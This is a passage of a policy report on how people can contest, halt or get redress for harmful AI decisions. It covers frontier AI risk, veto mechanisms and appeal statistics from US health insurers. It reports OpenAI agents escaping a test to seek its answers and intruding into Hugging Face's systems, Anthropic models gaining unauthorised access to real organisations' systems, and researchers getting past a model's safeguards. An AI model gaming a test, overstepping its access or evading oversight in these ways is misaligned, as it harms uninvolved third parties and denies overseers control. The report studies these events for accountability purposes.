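Reed can object only if she can find out whose agent it is. Some agents already sign their requests to websites cryptographically, so a site can confirm that a request came from, say, OpenAI's software. But the signature identifies the company that runs the software, not the customer who gave the instructions.

A fuller system would work like car number plates. Each agent would carry a code and a contact address, and the company running it would keep a private record linking the code to a customer. Reed could send an objection to the address without learning her landlord's name, and a court or regulator could order the company to reveal it. The company would have to deal with false complaints and protect its sensitive records. People who want to do harm would remove the code, so banks and credit agencies should hold serious requests from unidentified agents until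 a named person confirms them.

Even a major AI company may take days to recognise its own agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test, and 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could stop the intrusion without identifying the operator because it controlled the targeted computers. Reed does not control her neighbours' inboxes, so she would need the operator identified in far less than four days.

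## Frontier AI risks that cannot be repaired

Every remedy in Dana Reed's case depends on her surviving the agency's mistake and on the agency obeying a ruling against it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, might cause harm that removes one or both of these conditions. If an AI helped someone spread an engineered virus that killed most of humanity, few people would remain to receive compensation, and perhaps no court to order it. People might survive a permanent loss of control over an AI system. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set up by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. After that, a court could still rule against the developer, but nobody could make the system obey.

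Compensation fails even in disasters much smaller than human extinction. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that kills 10 million people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The damages would be $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output for a year, and selling the entire company would cover 1% of them. Liability is also too weak a deterrent beforehand. If the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. Insurance cannot fill the gap because no insurer has $100 trillion.

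When harm cannot be repaired, the remaining protections are a veto or a limit set in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become irreversible.

The likelihood of such a disaster is disputed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. This is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable either. Nearly everyone alive bears this risk, including people who have never used AI, and arguably so do people not yet born.

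### Who can stop a developer today

| Who | What they can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Their own training, tests and releases | They cannot stop competitors |
| The US government | Foreign access, through export controls | No statute gives it a general power to block a release |
| The European Commission | The supply of a general-purpose model in the EU, with fines for refusal | It cannot stop training or use elsewhere |
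| Cloud and chip companies | The computing power they supply | They earn money from the developer |
| Courts | Conduct that breaks existing law | Claimants usually have to show an injury of their own, which is hard for a risk that everyone shares |

Cloud companies could probably act fastest, but they have mixed motives. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models. Perez would give public authorities emergency power to order cloud companies to interrupt a system, so that the decision would not depend on a company's willingness to lose a customer.

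### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using either version, which led Anthropic to withdraw both from everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

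Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had cited national security without giving specific details. A report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities, had prompted the directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

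The government took a frontier model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, so speed need not be an obstacle. But the directive, as Anthropic describes it, covered only foreign nationals, so American staff could have kept using the models inside the company and training the next one. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the directive was also largely a false alarm, although Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion.

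The government had no law designed for the purpose. Perez points out that an executive order on frontier AI, signed shortly before the directive, explicitly does not authorise compulsory approval of new models. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 later that month at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

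### The July intrusion

OpenAI (2026) reported in July that the agents that broke out of its test that month were looking for the test's answers. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and had not agreed to the risk. Its staff detected the intrusion with the help of their own AI tools and stopped it.

Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to analyse the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff then ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. A small hospital or charity would probably not have had the model or the people to run it.

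OpenAI's managers had far more power to stop the agents, but they missed an early chance. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 records of past tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

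The UN panel warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, which may be better at hiding what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary liability. They are right about incidents like this one, where the victim is a company that can count its losses and hire lawyers. Heavy liability for small escapes would also give developers a reason to improve containment before a worse one, but only if the small escapes happen first.

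### What the White House Accord gives outsiders

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the message to companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

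Good auditors may persuade a board to delay a dangerous model. But the Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. If the board ignores the auditors, the Accord gives them no legal power to block the release. The White House is considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

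### A supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer counts only if it gives a named person, a date, and a number that others can measure, and either describes a stop that someone has used or tested or admits that nobody has done so. A company could not meet this high standard with a general statement about taking safety seriously.

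Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor inside each company, with the same access as an employee. The supervisor could stop the company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents operate outside a test environment. Developers would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so that no company pays its own supervisor directly. The proposal is based on banking, where supervisors can escalate from asking questions to giving orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that this is no guarantee, since the Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed.

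Developers would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and each review takes 90. One team completes about four reviews a year while the company builds six models. A second team would clear the backlog, but the company would still finish each new model 30 days before the review of the previous one ended. The company therefore needs to publish a rule beforehand on which checks must be complete before it takes the next step.

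For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish. A contract would later give the supervisor the power to order a stop, and its limits on training and release would take effect only once enough companies had signed. A company could still withdraw when a stop became expensive, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight needs a law. Three of them disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in companies keeping such records. A more basic limitation is that the supervisor would be an expert whom the risk-bearers did not choose. The expert may estimate a danger well, but technical expertise can't settle how much danger everyone else should accept.

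### Asking the public

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and public consent in the form of "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed the statement.

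The policy writer Dean Ball objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The statement does leave out who would count as the public, how they would decide and what share would have to agree. An American opinion poll would be a poor substitute for consent from people in Nigeria or Bangladesh, who would bear the same risk.

A citizens' assembly could give a more considered answer. Organisers draw people by lot, pay them, let them question experts from several sides and ask them for a recommendation. If 100 people were drawn from the whole world in proportion to population, about 17 would be Chinese and four American. Such an assembly would be fair to the risk-bearers, but the American government is unlikely to let it bind American companies.

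Governments can also ignore assemblies they set up themselves. France gathered 150 citizens in 2019 to propose climate measures, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". He later rejected some, and parliament weakened others. To give an assembly a real veto, a law would have to bar development beforehand from going past a certain point without the assembly's approval.

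The assembly's question would also need care. Members could usefully set conditions that a supervisor can check, for example that a developer may not train a larger model until it has explained any escape from a test environment. An acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in a million, would be less useful because nobody can measure such a small probability for a new kind of AI.

### Chips that need several governments' approval

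*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way for several governments to enforce shared limits. Each advanced AI chip would contain a secure processor that blocks computations that break agreed rules, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety tests. The chip would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them cryptographically. Each approver would probably be a major state or a group of states, and smaller states might share one signature.

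Each approver could therefore veto a change, which makes it hard for one government to use the chips against its rivals. But the veto covers new rules rather than dangerous AI itself, so if scientists discovered a new danger, the government least worried about it could block the rule that would limit it.

An expiry date reverses this. If each set of rules lasted three months and the chips then locked unless all the approvers signed again, any approver could halt AI development by refusing. Aarne and Petrie see a case for this, since development that could endanger humanity would need every major stakeholder's consent. But one government could also demand concessions for its signature, or secretly free its own chips from the rules and then let everyone else's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules, or keeping a basic set that allows ordinary uses of AI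 but not research on more powerful models.

Governments would also have to prefer the agreement to a race. In a simplified version of Aarne and Petrie's calculation, the present balance of power between two blocs is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first bloc to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, breaking it is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 when there is no catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is better if the chance of catastrophe is above about 11%. If winning is worth 3, the chance has to exceed 56%. The agreement is therefore fragile if a government expects to dominate the world by winning, or does not believe the warnings of catastrophe.

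Nobody has built this system at scale. Governments would have to inspect chip factories, track chips and deal with those already in use, and they would be unlikely to accept this unless they took the danger about as seriously as they take nuclear weapons.

### The case against a public veto

If everyone had a veto, AI development would stop at once, because even one refusal per million people would mean about 8,000 vetoes. A majority vote avoids this, but it exposes the minority to a risk they rejected. The best reply to this objection is that nobody can opt out of this kind of risk alone, so some people will decide for the rest under any arrangement. At present those people are mostly the managers of a few companies, and a public vote would at least include those who bear the risk.

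Delaying advanced AI also harms the people it would have helped. Suppose it would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A one-year delay would then mean a million more deaths, and would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Anyone who takes a 10% risk seriously will think a year's delay could easily achieve that. But a pause may not reduce the risk at all if researchers learn nothing during it, and a dying patient could reasonably object to waiting for no purpose. The veto should therefore apply to the most dangerous steps and not to existing medical tools.

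Rivals who continue after a veto are a harder problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, but says that democracies feel they must keep their lead over China and that stronger global agreements are unlikely. If one country's public vetoes a project and another country finishes it, the first public bears the same risk with less influence over it. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have accepted checks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Limits that start only when enough countries or companies have joined would keep the first to sign from falling behind, but would leave everyone exposed to the risk until then.

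Finally, a government could use a power to stop AI for its own ends, such as punishing a company that criticised it or reserving the best models for its army. The June directive is a fair reason to worry, because officials shut off a widely used product without publishing their evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest rules that would make this harder, including a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast appeal and a published reason for every override. Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to show that body the Amazon report within days, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of weaker models.

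## Measuring whether people can use the path

To find out whether people can use a path, someone has to follow those a system has harmed from the decision to the remedy and count how many drop out on the way. An emergency stop with good rules is little use if the people who need it don't know whom to call, and an appeal form can be on an agency's website for years without getting anyone's money back.

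### Six stages

Suppose the benefits agency does this for 1,000 households that it wrongly suspended, with gloomier results than the earlier examples assumed.

| Stage | Figure to collect | Households left | What a low figure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | Share who received a notice | 940 | Wrong addresses, or decisions that nobody announced |
| Aware of the route | Share of those notified who can say how to object | 630 | A notice that hides or omits the route |
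| Applied | Share of those aware who objected | 315 | Cost, long forms, fear, or a belief that objecting is pointless |
| Answered in time | Share of applicants who got an answer before serious harm | 270 | Too few reviewers, or slow suppliers |
| Succeeded | Share of those answered who won | 216 | Hollow reviews |
| Restored | Share of winners who got back everything they lost | 200 | Rulings that nobody carries out |

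The path repaired a fifth of the errors, but the agency could truthfully report that it answered 86% of these appeals in time and that 80% of those households won. The table can also guide spending. Perfect reviewers would raise the final figure from 200 to 250. Persuading three-quarters of the informed households to apply, instead of half, would raise it to 300.

The agency doesn't know which 1,000 suspensions were wrong. Appeals bring some cases to its attention, but it has no indication of whether the households that didn't appeal were eligible. Most organisations therefore publish only how many people appealed and how many succeeded.

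### American health insurers in 2024

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover people who are over 65 or disabled. They often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health research organisation KFF analysed data that the insurers reported to the government.

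Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials (11.5%), leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers wholly or partly overturned about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7%).

If a fifth of the unchallenged denials were also wrong, there would be about 726,000 errors on top of the 380,000, and appeals would have corrected about a third of the total. If a tenth were wrong, appeals would have corrected about half, and if a twentieth were, about two-thirds.

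People who appeal are not a random sample, so we can't apply the 80.7% to everyone and infer 2.9 million further errors. Those who appeal are more likely to have a strong case and a doctor willing to argue it. Some also win because they send a document that was missing from the first request, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable. The same caution applies to the 30% of appealed moderation decisions that online platforms reverse.

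Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, hint at how much selection can affect success rates. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals. The services differ in other ways, but the higher success rate for equipment is what one would expect if only people with the strongest cases appealed equipment denials.

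This doesn't mean that the unchallenged denials were mostly right, because someone too ill or confused to appeal may have needed the treatment most.

### Auditing decisions that nobody challenged

Checking a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone complained about them, would replace the guess of a fifth with evidence. The US health department's Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

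Investigators sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and excluded those outside the study's scope. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked each remaining file. If a case depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three had to agree before the investigators counted the treatment as necessary. They estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules and that traditional Medicare would probably have approved them. The sample was small, so the true figure could be as low as 8.9% or as high as 19.3%.

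That comes to about 1,631 wrong denials in the week. Insurers reversed about 343 of them within three months, so the path corrected roughly a fifth of the errors. In the sample, insurers had reversed every wrong denial that someone appealed. The path therefore missed the other errors because too few people appealed, not because insurers' reviewers upheld wrong denials.

A fifth is lower than any of the 2024 estimates, but people appealed fewer denials in 2019, and the investigators counted only reversals of denials they judged to be wrong. KFF's total also includes appeals that succeeded because of new documents. Appeals probably correct between a fifth and a half of these errors. Narrowing that range would require repeating the audit.

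Audits also catch faults that individual appeals would miss. One insurer reviewed a $108 physical therapy bill only because the investigators had asked for the file. It found that its software had wrongly classified an in-network provider as out-of-network, and that the same error might have affected 163 other claims.

The benefits agency could check 200 unchallenged suspensions a month for $16,000. If 20 proved wrong, it could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between 7% and 15%. It would have to repair those 20 immediately and look for other suspensions with the same fault.

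### Why the 2025 figures look different

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. KFF measured different things in 2025 and an earlier year, so comparing the two doesn't show that insurers became harsher at both steps.

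The 2024 figures come from counts that insurers must send to the government. The 2025 figures come from percentages on the websites of the six largest insurers, whose reports covered 69% of enrolled patients. The 12% leaves out urgent requests, and the 67% may include rulings by outside reviewers. KFF also weighted each insurer by its number of patients, not its number of requests.

The average denial rate can depend on whether insurers are weighted by requests or by patients. In 2024 UnitedHealth handled 1.0 request per patient and denied 12.8%, while Elevance handled 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If each had a million patients, they would together deny 254,000 of 4 million requests, or 6.4%. Weighting the same two rates by patients gives 8.5%. By denial rate, UnitedHealth looks three times as strict as Elevance, but each denied about 13 requests per 100 patients.

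In the new reports, insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, but automatic review is not required in Medicaid or marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that this requirement gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look harder at appeals. If so, an overturn rate depends partly on whether upheld denials automatically get an independent review.

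### What is known about insurers' algorithms

These are not all AI decisions, and the published data do not show which ones are. A 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, found that 84% of 93 health insurers used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business, which could mean anything from sorting mail to recommending a denial. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny using AI and similar technology.

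The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program used by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews requests for care after a hospital stay. Patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan patients' care and does not decide coverage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

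That question was still open in March 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* on which documents the company must hand over. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the timing cannot show which was responsible.

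The plaintiffs also say the algorithm has a "90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In their 2023 complaint, they based that number on the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed, so it is weak evidence about denials that nobody appealed.

Better data exist for nursing facilities, where naviHealth does use the program. In June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials there, and insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). For naviHealth's denials, the figure was 97%. An industry group replied that data from 2024 are out of date (MedCity News, 2026). These reversals are strong evidence that something was wrong with the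 first decisions, but not that an algorithm made them. Insurers as a whole also denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals, according to KFF, and UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of care.

### Why people don't appeal

Many people do not know that they can challenge a decision. In a 2023 KFF survey of 3,605 insured American adults, about 60% were unaware of their legal right to appeal and 76% did not know which government agency to call, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Awareness of Martha's Rule in English hospitals is similarly low.

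Other people know they have the right to challenge a decision but expect to lose. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports that only about half of the privately insured adults who had experienced a denial challenged it, according to a 2025 survey. The rest often thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. The outcomes partly justified their doubts about whether a challenge would help. Of the people who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% got the treatment and a quarter got a different one, but the insurer still refused a third. Nearly 80% of those who had an answer had waited two weeks or more. In an earlier survey that TechTarget describes, 29% of people who had not challenged an unexpected medical bill said it was too small to be worth the trouble.

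"About half" and 11.5% aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. The Commonwealth Fund asked younger people with different insurance, and a survey can only count denials that people noticed and remember. The government's data include every denial, even those that a doctor's office dealt with by ordering something else.

Automated decisions add their own obstacles. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reviews evidence that American states using algorithms have failed to tell people about decisions, explain them adequately or describe how to appeal. It also cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of those 230 had found no instructions or had never received a reply.

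### What gets more people to respond

The best experiments are on letters offering refunds, not on appeals. *Encouraging consumers to claim redress* (Adams and Hunt, 2013) reports a trial with a British financial firm that was writing to almost 200,000 former customers about a fault in how it had sold them a product. Each customer got a randomly chosen version of the letter. The response rate was 1.5% for the firm's own version and almost 12% for the best combination of changes with a reminder.

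| Change to the letter | Effect on the response rate |
|---|---|
| Clearer key points at the top | +3.8 percentage points |
| 40% less text | +1.4 points |
| A sentence in bold saying that a claim takes five minutes | +1.4 points |
| The regulator's logo | None |
| The chief executive's signature | A small fall |

A reminder worked better after three weeks than after six, and better still if the letter had the clearer points. These are large gains from some editing, but 88% of customers did not respond even to the best letter. The average refund was only £21, so some may have decided not to bother.

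*Addressing redress letters* (Adams, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) tested similar changes on 31,774 customers who might have received bad investment advice. With much more money at stake, 67% of customers responded, and no new version had a higher response rate than the firm's own letter. One that stressed the opportunity for a review lowered the rate by 4.2 percentage points. A version headed "ACTION REQUIRED" slightly raised the share of customers who asked for a review and proved eligible, from 6.1% to 7%. Better wording seems to help most when almost nobody is responding, so a deployer should test its letters instead of relying on a template. *Motor finance redress scheme firm-led communications* (2026) describes how the UK's financial regulator was still testing letters in March 2026, before a mass refund scheme for car loans.

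A deployer can also start a later stage of review without requiring people to respond. Patients must make the first appeal to a Medicare Advantage insurer themselves or through their doctors, but if they lose, they don't have to apply again to reach the independent reviewer.

### Test complaints and stop drills

A test complaint is an invented or volunteered case for which the tester already knows the right answer. The researchers who reported 50 AI-generated nude images to X used this method, as did US Senate staff who in 2023 telephoned 120 mental health providers listed by Medicare Advantage plans. The staff could get an appointment only 18% of the time, although the printed lists looked adequate.

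The benefits agency already hides old files among its reviewers' work, but that checks only the reviewers. To test the whole path, an outside body could create ten fictional households a month, give each a false payroll entry, and have testers follow the agency's letter as a claimant would. At $80 a case, the reviews would cost $800 a month. A path that works for a patient official with a laptop may not work for Dana Reed, so some testers should have poor English, no printer or only an hour free in the evening.

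A stop drill does the same for the stop line. The outside body places 35 calls on a day that staff do not know in advance and times how long the AI keeps suspending people. During the faulty data feed described earlier, the AI would wrongly suspend 22 or 23 households each extra working day. The drill should switch the system off, because a tabletop discussion would not reveal that one server is still running. It should also include the restart, and nobody should lose a payment because of the drill. Testers have to keep these calls out of the agency's ordinary statistics, or the drills would make the line look busier than it is.

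### The UN's criteria

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, list eight criteria for complaint processes outside the courts. The last applies to processes that a company runs itself.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The intended users trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | A survey of people who lost as well as those who won |
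| Accessible | People know about it and get help with barriers | Notified, aware and applied |
| Predictable | The steps, time frames and possible outcomes are clear | Answered in time |
| Equitable | People can get the information and advice they need | Success rates with and without an adviser |
| Transparent | Parties hear about progress, and the public about performance | Published counts for every stage |
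| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies respect human rights | Succeeded and restored, plus audits |
| A source of continuous learning | The organisation uses complaints to prevent new harm | Repeat errors from the same cause |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults users on the design | Changes that the claimants' panel obtained |

The criteria cover important things that the six stages leave out. A process could restore everyone's money and still humiliate them, or correct the same payroll error every month without anyone fixing the feed. But the criteria have no numerical thresholds, so a company can claim to meet them by pointing to its policies. That claim is much harder to defend when the stage figures show that few people get through.

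### How to make each figure look good

| Figure | How to improve it without helping anyone | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | Count letters sent | Ask a random sample whether the letter arrived |
| Aware | Survey people who have already called | Survey people with adverse decisions, and ask them to describe the route |
| Applied | Get people to withdraw before the denial, so that it never counts | Publish withdrawn and dismissed cases |
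| Answered in time | Start the clock when the file is "complete", or publish only the median | Count from the first contact, and publish the slowest tenth |
| Succeeded | Refuse easy cases first and approve them on appeal | Publish counts, and audit the first decisions |
| Restored | Count the ruling as the remedy | Check bank payments and corrected records |
| Audits and drills | Choose the files, or warn the staff | Let an outsider choose both |

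A median response time can hide long delays. If an insurer answers 51 requests in a day and 49 in two months, its median is one day. Medicare Advantage insurers reported a median of about one day for standard requests in 2025, but did not have to report how many took longer than the law allows.

An overturn rate is especially easy to present favorably, because a high rate can be cited as evidence that appeals work and a low rate as evidence that the first decisions were right. A rate of 0% is also ambiguous, because insurers do not have to say whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed.

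Real improvements can also make a figure worse. Some insurers waive prior authorization for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. This spares many patients a delay, but it removes easy approvals from the count, so the denial rate rises. An insurer could lower its denial rate by requiring authorization for routine care and approving all of it.

The simplest way to avoid scrutiny is to publish figures where nobody can find them. KFF could not find the marketplace report of one large insurer. In July 2026 the US government told insurers that a page does not count as public if people cannot reach it through ordinary navigation. It has also proposed requiring insurers to publish counts as well as percentages.

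### A checklist

Anyone judging a deployer's path can ask for these eight things, with the records behind each answer:

- the number of people who received a notice, by region and group
- an outside survey of whether they knew how to object
- the number who objected, withdrew, won and lost
- the slowest tenth of answer times, counted from the first contact
- proof that winners got back their money and that other organisations corrected their records
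- the error rate in a random audit of unchallenged decisions
- the result of the last test complaint and the last unannounced stop drill
- one change that the deployer made to the system because of what these figures showed
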